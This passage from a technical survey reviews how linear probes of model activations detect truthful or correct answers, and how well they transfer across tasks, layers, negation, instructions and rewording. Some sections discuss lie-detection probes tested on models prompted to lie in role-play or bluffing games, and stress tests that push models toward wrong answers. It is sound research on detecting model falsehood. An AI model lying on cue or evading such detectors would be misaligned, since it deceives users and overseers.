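The test with plausible falsehoods comes closest to isolating one factor, because it keeps the templates and topics and changes mainly how probable the false statements are. Most of the signal remains. MMLU changes the form of the text, which is still written by people, and transfer succeeds there too. A question format alone is therefore not enough to make a statement probe fail, at least in Llama-3.1-8B with plain prompts. Chat formatting may be harder, since *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly in chat settings.

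No test isolates the effect of the model writing the text itself. Servedio and colleagues keep the single-sentence form for statements the model writes, but they also change the subject matter and select questions on which the model is undecided. Bao and colleagues' TriviaQA test adds a question to the input and leaves easy questions in. Any of these choices could explain the failure on one set and the partial success on the other.

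The position of the decisive word is another possible cause. The word usually comes at the end of template sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", next to the token that the probe uses, but it can come anywhere in a sentence that the model composes freely. For example, "sheep" is near the end of the Roquefort sentence that the classifier got right and near the start of the paraphrase that it got wrong. One pair of sentences proves little, but earlier work summarized in *Not One Belief* (2026) found that truthfulness signals are concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer. Probes trained on a model's answers can take advantage of this concentration.

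The meaning of the label changes most in the citation study. A reference to a court case makes no claim that could be true or false, and the label records only whether the case exists. Even a perfect truth direction for sentences might not apply to such references. Naboulsi's test also changes the author, the position of the activations and the length of the surrounding text, so it can't show which of these changes made the probe fail.

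Length is the least studied of the differences. Bao and colleagues used only short answers and summaries and named longer ones as an open problem, and Servedio and colleagues tested one sentence at a time. Researchers could measure the effect of length by giving the model the same claim as a bare sentence, as a reply to a question and in the middle of a long answer, while keeping its label the same.

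## Probes trained on the model's own answers

Naboulsi's best citation probe was trained on citations that the same model wrote. Training on a model's own output avoids the mismatch between sentences a researcher wrote and text the model generates, but the probe may still fail on new kinds of questions, such as arithmetic if it was trained on trivia answers. Most of the experiments below label each training answer by whether it is correct.

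### Where in an answer the signal sits

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four open models, two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer questions from ten datasets without restricting the form of the answers. Most earlier work on generated answers probed the last token, but a long answer may continue well past the part that determines whether it is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", correctness depends on "Hartford". Orgad and colleagues call such tokens the exact answer tokens, because changing them would change whether the answer is correct. When the possible answers did not form a fixed list, they often used a language model to find these tokens. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) applies the same idea to the question, where the exact tokens name the subject and the property asked about.

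The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of the two models. In Winobias, the model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. The last row uses no probe and scores an answer by the lowest logit among its exact tokens. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.

| Signal | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, mathematics | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, mathematics |
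|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

The first row shows the probe at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so it can only predict whether the model will get the question right. It scores between 0.72 and 0.82, and on trivia with Mistral it beats the probe at the end of the answer. Much of what a correctness probe detects may therefore be the difficulty of the question. Scores are higher at the exact answer tokens, which suggests that the activation there adds information about the answer itself.

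A second experiment by Orgad and colleagues supports this. They sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe scored highest. All 30 answer the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot affect which one is chosen. This hardly changed accuracy on trivia questions that Mistral mostly got right, but it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some of the groups of questions where the model had no preference for the right answer. By contrast, Servedio and colleagues trained classifiers that barely beat guessing on questions that a model got right half the time. They used older models and the last token of a whole sentence, either of which might explain the difference.

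Confident mistakes remain hard to detect. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognize kinds of error on TriviaQA. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

### Transfer measured against the model's own confidence

To test transfer, Orgad and colleagues found the best token and layer for each dataset, trained probes at that position on the nine other datasets, and tested them on the original one. They scored each probe by max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 gets 0.7. This measure shows whether two tasks share a line in activation space, even if the direction is reversed between them. It overstates how well a probe would work for someone who didn't know its sign. Random probes also average slightly above 0.5, because the score cannot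 fall below that.

Most pairs of datasets scored above 0.5, but for most pairs little or none of this apparent transfer was left after Orgad and colleagues subtracted the score of the lowest-logit method on the same test set. The exceptions were groups of tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and questions about film roles, which all require recall of facts, and among three common-sense tasks. Transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics was stronger in one direction than the other, and they could not explain why. They concluded that models have several notions of truth, each tied to a skill, and that earlier evidence for a universal one may have been overstated.

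Subtracting the logit baseline is a better test of whether a transferred probe is useful than of whether it detects a signal that many tasks share. A probe that only matches the logits has no practical use, but the two could agree because both reflect a shared signal, such as confidence. The baseline also differs greatly between datasets. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the lowest logit gives a score of 0.87 on film-review sentiment and 0.53 on Winobias, so a transferred probe scoring 0.70 would fall below the baseline on the reviews and exceed it on Winobias. Low baselines may account for some of the apparent transfer among common-sense tasks.

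### The angles between seven probes

Azizian and colleagues also compared the probes' directions. They used seven datasets: Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA for general knowledge, SQuAD for questions about a passage, BioASQ for biology, SVAMP for simple arithmetic, and GSM8K for longer word problems. Their main results come from the last of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 28 layers, at the token that marks the end of the answer. They report similar results at the token before it, at a layer three-quarters of the way through the model, and in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

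Probes trained on Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA worked on one another's answers. Probes for biology and mathematics did not transfer to other datasets, and most other combinations had considerably lower AUROC than a probe trained on the test task. These groupings match those of Orgad and colleagues, even though the two studies probe different tokens, so token position is unlikely to be the only reason that probes fail to transfer.

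Most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5, but the pair from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, was above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between the cosine and the AUROC lost in transfer had a magnitude of 0.59, with directions at a smaller angle losing less. The angle therefore accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues describe the angle as the cause of the failures, but a correlation can't show that. The angle also can't explain why transfer works one way and not the other, because it stays the same when the training and test sets are swapped. The seven datasets give 42 combinations of training and test set but only 21 angles. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a similarity measure that fits transfer scores better.

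The word "orthogonal" in their title is also generous. Each activation in this model has 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in so many dimensions typically have a cosine of about

1 / √3584 ≈ 0.017

in size. A cosine of 0.3 would count as near-orthogonal under their definition, yet it is about 18 times as large as that. Activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so we should expect two fitted probes to overlap more than two random vectors would. Still, a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 may point to a partly shared signal.

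### Probes that use few coordinates

For a second comparison, Azizian and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large θ with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This sets many entries to zero, so the probe uses only some of the 3,584 coordinates. These sparse probes were as accurate as the ordinary ones. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of their coordinates, but most pairs of probes shared less than 15%.

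Sparse probes that share no coordinates can still transfer, so small overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. When two coordinates rise and fall together, as truth and the cue do in the introduction's toy data, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and probes trained on different datasets may use different ones. Many coordinates of real activations are correlated, though rarely so closely.

A two-dimensional map of the activations showed a separate cluster for most tasks, with right and wrong answers mixed inside each one. Azizian and colleagues think this is probably why transfer fails, but tasks in separate clusters can still share a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. If the tasks differed only in their average activation, they would form equally distinct clusters, and a shared direction would still rank the answers within each task correctly.

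### What happens when tasks are mixed

Even if a probe trained on one task fails on others, a probe trained on several tasks might learn what they have in common. Azizian and colleagues tested this in several steps, each time comparing the result with a probe trained only on the target task.

They first trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh. Whichever task they left out, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that task. This looks much less favourable than Liu and colleagues' result, where probes trained only on other tasks kept about two-thirds of the accuracy above chance. Liu and colleagues had 41 training datasets rather than six, and their answers came from researchers and datasets rather than from the model being probed.

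The next experiment gave the six other directions a better chance. Azizian and colleagues took labelled answers from the target task but allowed the new probe to use only a weighted sum of the directions already fitted to the other tasks:

θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α₆θ₆

Fitting the probe then means finding six weights and a threshold instead of thousands of numbers. For example, suppose that two other tasks have the directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 0), where the first coordinate is truth and the second is a cue that reverses between the tasks. Adding them cancels the cue and gives (2, 0, 0), so the restricted probe can recover truth. But if the target task's own direction is (1, 0, 2), no weighted sum of the two can match it, because both have 0 in the third coordinate.

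The restricted probe did worse than the target task's own probe, so the best direction for a task lies partly outside the span of the other tasks' directions. In the example, the missing third coordinate could be a distinct kind of correctness, or it could be a cue that works only on that dataset and that a general probe should ignore. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because the comparison probe can use any cue that helps in-domain.

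Azizian and colleagues also trained a joint probe on all seven tasks and compared it with a probe made by adding the seven separate directions. The two performed about equally well, and only slightly worse than the probes trained for each task. Azizian and colleagues argue that the separate directions must be nearly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would have interfered when added. However, adding copies of one shared direction would do no harm either. The small shortfall means that a single linear probe can work fairly well on all seven tasks if it is trained on examples of each.

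More flexible probes did not help with unseen tasks. The researchers trained a network with 16 small probes and a component that chooses among them based on the activation. When trained on six tasks, this network matched an ordinary linear probe trained on the same six. It performed worse than a probe trained on the target task, even when the researchers tuned the network's settings on that task.

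### A cautious threshold for an unseen task

Someone using a probe on new kinds of question may care most about not accepting wrong answers. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers the probe accepts, at or below 30% on a task absent from training. Standard conformal prediction sets the threshold so that at most about 30% of held-out wrong answers from the training tasks score above it. A second version also allows for differences between tasks. Recall is the share of right answers the probe accepts.

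| Threshold | Average false positive rate | 80th percentile of false positive rate | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's default | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Conformal, several tasks | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The standard method meets the target on average but misses it badly for some tasks. Its guarantee assumes that new wrong answers score like the old ones, which is not true on a new task. The more cautious version is safer, but it rejects about three-quarters of the right answers. Average recall is higher than the false positive rate in every row, whereas random ranking would make the two equal. Some signal therefore transfers to the unseen tasks, but too little for a dependable filter.

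### A training label without reference answers

Another way to improve transfer is to change what the probe learns to predict. Kossen, Han and colleagues train semantic entropy probes, which use a measure of the model's uncertainty in place of correctness. To compute semantic entropy, a researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

−Σ p log p

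where p is the share of the answers in each group. If nine of ten answers are "Columbia" and one is "Charleston", the entropy is about 0.33. If ten answers split evenly among five cities, it is about 1.61. The sampling is expensive, but after training, the probe estimates the result from activations alone. The label also needs no reference answer, so it is available for questions that nobody has checked.

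According to Azizian and colleagues, Kossen and colleagues found that training on semantic entropy made transfer to new tasks less sensitive to the choice of layer. This is a narrower benefit than general transfer. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0, the same as one that is right ten times. Semantic entropy therefore does not detect consistent mistakes, which were also the hardest for Orgad and colleagues' probes to recognize.

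### A direction from science questions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported mixed transfer in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They fitted a mass-mean direction to 50 science questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice exam set, by comparing the right option with the wrong ones for each question. To answer a new question, the method picks the option that scores highest along this direction. They scored the supplied answer options, not answers the model wrote, so the results are only indirect evidence about generated text.

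The table shows accuracy in percentage points relative to choosing the option to which the model assigns the highest length-adjusted probability. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most natural continuation of a text.

| Test set | Source of direction | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC science | ARC | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | ARC | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
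| MMLU chemistry | ARC | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | ARC | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag | ARC | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | +6.4 | −4.7 | −16.4 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The science direction helps on most of the factual exams, including world history, but hurts on HellaSwag. Even a direction fitted to HellaSwag does worse than probability in two of the three models, which is unsurprising because probability is a natural guide to how a text continues. The science direction scores 10 to 17 points below HellaSwag's own direction. On TruthfulQA, every transferred score is positive, but the loss relative to the dataset's own direction is 25 to 37 points. Transfer therefore fails more on TruthfulQA than on HellaSwag, despite the positive scores in the table.

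Armstrong and colleagues conclude from this pattern that models keep separate directions for separate notions of a correct answer, since the directions from ARC and TruthfulQA had a cosine below 0.17 in four of their five models. But their biology results show that a direction can transfer despite a low cosine. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions from ARC and MMLU biology had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction gained 20 points on biology, while biology's own direction gained nothing.

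The MMLU directions came from only 10 to 30 questions per subject, so the biology direction was probably mostly noise, and a noisy direction has a low cosine with everything. Suppose that two researchers estimate the same direction from separate small samples, and each estimate has a cosine of 0.5 with the true one. If their errors are independent, the two estimates will have a cosine of only about

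0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

although both aim at a single direction. A low cosine is good evidence of separate directions only if repeated estimates from the same task agree closely with one another.

The science direction did not carry over to the model's own answers. For a set of TriviaQA questions, Armstrong and colleagues sampled several answers to each and chose the one that scored highest along the direction. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the sampled answers. They blame the difference in format, because the generated answers were often long sentences and the training answers were short phrases, but they did not test whether matching the formats would solve the problem.

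### Before the model has answered

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares three small instruction-tuned models and finds that transfer depends on the model even when the task stays the same. The probes use the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer will be correct, as Orgad and colleagues' probes did at the end of the question.

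Kazei trained each probe on one of three sets of factual questions and tested it on the other two without refitting. The sets were PopQA, TriviaQA and ConfabQA, a new set of 784 questions, including ones about obscure facts and events after the models' training data ends. The margin is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the more common label.

| Model | Average margin, same dataset | Average margin, transferred | Share kept | Transfers with a positive margin |
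|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 points | +15.2 points | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 points | −7.0 points | −54% | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 points | −1.2 points | −14% | 3 of 6 |

On average, only Llama's probes still beat the baseline after transfer. Four of Gemma's six transfers beat it, but the other two, both tested on PopQA, fell far below it. Gemma's probe trained on ConfabQA was right on 38.3% of the PopQA questions, where labelling every answer as wrong would have scored 80.2%. It must therefore have labelled more than half of the wrong answers as correct. An unsuitable threshold may explain this, as it may for Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe.

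Llama's result may also reflect a shortcut. Kazei counts refusals as incorrect, and Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions, so a probe could do well by predicting refusals. When Kazei dropped the refusals and retrained, the new probes kept about 83% of Llama's in-domain advantage over a classifier that saw only the question. The check did not cover probes transferred to other datasets.

Model size does not seem to explain why Llama differs. Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model, but on PopQA its probe beat the question-only classifier by about 6 points, compared with 25 for Llama. Kazei suspects the cause is Llama's training, in which Meta taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models with and without that step.

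All three of Kazei's datasets test factual recall, and Azizian and colleagues found that probes transfer well between tasks of that kind. Llama's 81% is therefore no evidence that its probe would work on mathematics. The weak results for Gemma and Qwen show that, in small models, probes may not transfer well even from one set of trivia questions to another.

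## Counting, arithmetic, layers and instructions

Azizian and colleagues found that probes for arithmetic answers did not transfer to trivia. Arithmetic and trivia questions differ in subject, wording and how much work it takes to check an answer. To study the amount of work, Poulis and colleagues wrote three kinds of arithmetic statement and six kinds of statement about which countries cities are in. The same knowledge is enough to check all six.

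### Nine tasks of increasing difficulty

The last column describes probes trained and tested on the same task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

| Task | Example | Where a probe separates true from false |
|---|---|---|
| One city | The city of Paris is in France. | Almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| Negated city | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Almost perfectly by the early to middle layers |
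| Two cities joined by "and" | It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany. | Almost perfectly by the early to middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Almost perfectly by the early to middle layers |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late layers, with an AUROC of about 0.75 |
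| Counting, six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Munich, Athens, Boston, Berlin, Paris, Beijing. | Late layers, and poorly |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | Late layers, clearly at layer 25 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Late layers, much less clearly |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. | Late layers, less clearly still |

Difficulty here means the number of separate steps needed to check a statement. The arithmetic problems use whole numbers from 1 to 99, and the wrong results are off by at most 10, so a rough estimate is not enough. To reject "47 × 83 = 3,895", a model needs the exact product, 3,901.

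Each task has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. Poulis and colleagues fitted a logistic-regression probe, with no threshold, to the centred last-token activations at every layer. They repeated the experiments on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and two Google models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-2-9b-it.

### Where in the network truth becomes readable

Earlier studies often probed a single layer, such as the one where true and false statements separated best. Poulis and colleagues computed the same measure of separation for each of their tasks and found that it peaks at different layers. Even for simple facts, the best layer varies between models. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used pairs of true and false factual sentences to find the most readable layer in 14 small models. It ranged from the 10th of 28 layers in Llama-3.2-3B to the 20th of 32 in one of the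 Granite models. The best layer also depends on sentence form. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B peaks at layer 16 on a mix of joined statements and miscellaneous facts, two layers deeper than on simple templates.

Counting over two cities is an exception among the counting tasks, since a probe does as well on it as on plain facts. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model takes a shortcut. If the sentence claims that exactly two of two cities are in France, the model only has to check that both are, as it would for two statements joined by "and". They made versions with three and four cities to find out why longer lists are harder. Performance dropped at three cities and fell very little after that. If sentence length were the main cause, performance should have fallen steadily with each added city, so the need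 to count is the likelier explanation.

Arithmetic truth appears in late layers, which fits other findings on how models add. A model can hardly represent "37 + 15 = 52" as correct before it has computed 37 + 15. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes recover the numbers being added almost perfectly in early layers but the correct result only in deeper ones. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, probes for the digits of the result do little better than guessing through the early and middle layers and then improve abruptly.

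### From affirmative to negated statements, layer by layer

Probes with high in-domain scores can differ greatly in how well they transfer. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on plain city statements are almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 have an AUROC close to 0, as we would expect if they only detected whether the city and the country belong together. The probes from the middle layers rank the negated statements correctly, even though they were trained on the same sentences.

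Poulis and colleagues traced the change using the two directions that Bürger and colleagues had proposed, the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P. At each layer, they measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations lies along each direction.

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
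| 16 | smaller, and falling | larger |

These shares roughly predict the transfer results. If the two directions are at right angles, each share is proportional to the square of that direction's length, so t_P is about √(0.38 / 0.1) ≈ 1.9 times as long as t_G at layer 7. In the earlier calculation for mass-mean probes, a ratio this large almost completely reverses the ranking of negated statements, and equal lengths, as at layer 12, leave that ranking at chance. The match is only approximate because the probes here use logistic regression.

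Bürger and colleagues also analysed layer 12, in a slightly older version of the same Llama model. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two truth directions as a temporary stage in the model's processing. At layer 12, the model is partway between representing whether the city and country match and representing whether the whole sentence is true, so both signals are strong. A few layers later, the general signal, t_G, has grown and dominates. This limits the claim that truth occupies two dimensions but supports the claim that a general direction exists.

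*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests a mechanism. It tested models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier could detect the "not" almost perfectly by layer 4 from the activation at the negated word. Attention heads around layer 14 then passed a combined meaning, such as "solid" for "not gas", to the last token, and switching off those heads sharply reduced the number of correct answers. If the model treats statements about cities similarly, the last token in layers 4 to 10 would not yet reflect the effect of "not". This evidence is indirect because the paper studied how models complete a sentence, not how they represent its truth.

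The reversal can last longer in other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative statements at layer 14 of 28. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, whereas a general direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated ones. Vicidomini chose layer 14 using only affirmative statements, and a layer that does very well on those can be one where transfer to negation fails completely.

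### Why harder tasks resist transfer

The probe trained on plain city statements transfers well to negated and joined statements from the middle layers onward, but poorly to all the counting tasks. Training on a harder task doesn't help much. A probe trained on counting over two cities has an AUROC of about 0.6 on lists of five, and a probe trained on sums with two operations scores about 0.65 on sums with three.

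These scores need their in-domain references. A probe trained on lists of five cities itself reaches only about 0.75, so the transferred probe recovers roughly

(0.60 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 40%

of the available room above chance. Most of the gap between 0.6 and a perfect score would remain even with the right training data. Poulis and colleagues attribute the failures on harder tasks to the activations themselves, in which true and false statements are heavily mixed.

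As with the 70% accuracy of Liu and colleagues' probes, the cause could be gaps in what the model can judge, even if it has a single truth direction. Suppose that it reaches the right verdict on a share q of the statements, that these separate perfectly along the truth direction, and that all the others get the same middling score. The probe then ranks every pair correctly except those in which both statements are undecided, where it has an even chance, so

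AUROC = 1 − (1 − q)² / 2

With q = 0.3, this gives about 0.755. We would therefore expect an AUROC of 0.75 on lists of five cities if the model could judge about three in ten of the lists without writing anything down. On this reading, the truth direction still works, but the model has not judged the other lists.

Measuring how often the model judges the statements correctly when asked would help to test this, but Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with model performance to future work. Vicidomini recommends measuring performance first, because a probe on a task that the model can't do produces noise that is easy to mistake for a complicated representation. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic, locates most error-detecting components in the middle layers. If the correct result only forms later, the model may check a sum before it has computed the answer.

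The absence of a truth judgment in the model cannot explain every failure, though. The in-domain probe for counting over two cities is almost perfect, so the model evidently has the information, yet probes trained on other tasks still do badly there. The in-domain probe may rely on something specific to that format, such as whether the two listed cities belong together. Otherwise, the model represents the truth of these sentences along a different direction, which would be evidence against a universal truth direction.

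Poulis and colleagues also suggest that difficulty explains why statement probes transferred less well to exam and trivia questions in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. This is plausible for exam questions that need a calculation, but those questions also differ from the training statements in format and subject, and the experiments on cities and sums don't separate these causes.

### Asking the model to judge

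Most of the studies described so far gave the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with an instruction before them and the word "Answer:" after them. Their main instruction was "Is the following correct?" Others asked whether the statement was true or false, or whether the model could evaluate the truthfulness of the statement or of an arithmetic expression.

Adding an instruction changed the truth direction. Probes trained with an instruction had low cosine similarity to probes trained without one, while probes trained under different instructions were closely aligned. Instructions also made truth readable later in the network for sums and the counting tasks, but hardly affected plain, negated or joined facts.

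A probe trained on bare statements often did worse when the same statements came with the instruction asking for a judgement. For sums, the drop in accuracy was large in the layers where arithmetic truth first appears in bare statements, and it shrank in later layers. For plain and negated city statements, the drop was confined to a few layers.

When training and test statements both carried the instruction, some transfers improved greatly.

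| Transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Bare statements | "Is the following correct?" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, negated and joined facts to one another | Good | Good |
| Sums to plain, negated and joined facts | Limited | Almost perfect |
| Other tasks to counting | Poor | Poor |

The second row is surprising because it includes probes trained on sums with two or three operations, where true and false statements overlap heavily. The missing-verdict account would explain it. If the model correctly classifies some of the hard sums as true or false, those examples are enough to reveal the truth direction, which then works almost perfectly on facts that the model classifies easily. Transfer from facts to sums would still fail on every sum that the model cannot classify.

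The instructed probes may detect the reply that the model is about to give. The last token comes just before that reply, so a direction for "yes" would work on sums and cities alike. Two details count against a simple version of this explanation. The directions stayed aligned whether the prompt called for "true" or "yes", and also when it asked whether the model was able to evaluate the statement, to which a literal reply would be "yes" whether or not the statement was true. A more abstract signal of approval could still explain the results.

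Extra words alone do not explain the change. With the meaningless prefix "Green table running bright.", truth emerged across the layers much as it did for bare statements. The prefix "Read the following sentence." altered the pattern but did not produce the same gains in transfer. The content of the instruction also matters, since the question about arithmetic expressions gave weaker transfer to facts than the general questions did.

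In the Llama models, the instruction mainly helped probes trained on sums to work on simple facts, whereas in the Gemma models it mainly helped probes trained on counting. Probes transferred poorly to the counting tasks in all four models, with or without instructions.

### What these models leave open

A transfer score therefore describes one combination of layer, prompt and difficulty. With the same model and the same sentences about cities, a researcher could find complete reversal on negated statements at layer 7 and successful transfer at a middle layer. Azizian and colleagues compared arithmetic with trivia at late layers, using answers that the model wrote. Poulis and colleagues did not test model-written answers. Whether asking a model to check its own answer would bring the arithmetic and trivia directions closer together is an open question.

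The four models are instruction-tuned and have between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The limit at three cities appears in all of them, but a larger model might count longer lists before the last token, which would raise the limit. A researcher who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth* suggested, in a comment on the 2024 blog post *how well do truth probes generalise*, that models develop more general representations as they grow, and perhaps also across the layers of one model. The change from t_P to t_G fits the suggestion about layers. Testing the suggestion about size would require running the same nine tasks on much larger models.

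The experiments also require the model to judge each statement in a single pass. If the model wrote out its reasoning first, the text could include the running count or the value of 37 + 15, and the task for a probe at the end of that text would be closer to checking a one-step fact.

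## Reworded statements, templates and surface cues

Poulis and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, used templates to write their statements about cities and sums. Templates make reliable labels easy to produce, but they also make the text very regular. A probe that detects those regularities can seem to transfer even if it has learned nothing about truth. Researchers have tested for this by rewording the statements and by comparing probes with methods that use only the text.

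### A perfect score that proves little

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested whether a probe can recognize lies on subjects it was not trained on. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered questions about 12 facts in each of three subjects (geography, science and history), once honestly and once with a lie. Nyoma trained a logistic-regression probe on one subject, using the last token's activation 70% of the way through the network, and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six pairs of training and test subjects.

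Every lie, however, followed a role-play prompt beginning "Let's play a fiction game", while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the role-play prompt would also score 1.000 on any subject. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. The results by layer fit that explanation. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, whereas probes can usually detect a statement's truth only at certain layers. The test was also small, with 12 lies and 12 honest answers giving only 144 pairs to rank.

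In a later experiment, Nyoma trained a probe on role-play lies and tested it on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.873 within one model family. This is better evidence that something beyond a single template transfers, but both prompts ask the model to say something false, so the probe may have detected that request. The probe also used a different kind of input than the earlier one, so the drop from 1.000 doesn't measure the effect of the template.

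One remedy is to put true and false answers after the same prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* pairs truthful answers from an ordinary assistant with false ones from personas such as a flat-earther, so the opening instructions alone reveal the label. It therefore includes a second version in which both answers come after the persona's instructions.

A template such as "The city of ... is in ..." is less misleading, because true and false statements share it. It still makes transfer easier than in ordinary prose, because the word that makes the statement true or false is always in the same place.

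### Unlikely words and probable sentences

A probe that detects unexpected words can separate true from false statements on any topic if the false ones come from random swaps. Even the more plausible falsehoods in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* may contain a cue, because the language models tended to produce certain values regardless of the subject of the sentence, and a probe could learn to recognize those values. Machine-written false answers, like those in Liu and colleagues' training mixture, can also contain stylistic cues.

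Probability is a more general version of the same cue. We can estimate how far it would carry a probe from the correlations that Marks and Tegmark measured between truth and log probability in LLaMA-2-70B. Suppose that the log probabilities of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, and that the classes are equally common. If the correlation is r, the averages of the two curves are

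d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations apart, and a score that consists only of log probability has

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Statement set | Correlation r | AUROC from probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Translations | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | below 0.01 |

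On these assumptions, a probe that tracked only probability would transfer almost perfectly from cities to Spanish translations. Testing it on the negated sets would show that it wasn't tracking truth, but comparing it with a baseline that uses only wording, such as Garg's, might not.

Prompts can also make a wrong answer more probable than the right one without using negation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* does this with prompts in which earlier questions have wrong answers and a scoring rule rewards those answers. A probe that follows probability then ranks a wrong answer to the next question above the right one.

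### New wording for an old probe

If a probe relies on surface cues, it should perform worse when the test data is reworded. Two studies that tested this got nearly opposite results, probably because they changed very different things.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 for probes trained on original answers and tested on reworded answers to new questions, about 7% below the score without rewording. The rewordings only added phrases such as "To be precise," or "Simply put," before the answer, so any cue inside the answer itself was still there.

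*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a harsher test. The researchers fitted a direction to TruthfulQA questions in five models, then paraphrased 106 held-out questions by replacing words, restructuring sentences, or translating the questions into another language and back. The AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every kind of paraphrase. They concluded that the direction depends heavily on the phrasing of the training questions. These scores alone cannot show whether a probe fitted to the paraphrases would have found a usable direction.

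### Retraining the probe on reworded text

Separating those possibilities requires training a new probe on the reworded text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 2,000 probes in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. Their results would fill the diagonal of a transfer table with original and reworded text on both axes, where each probe is trained and tested on the same kind of text. A low score on reworded text there can't come from a direction that failed to transfer.

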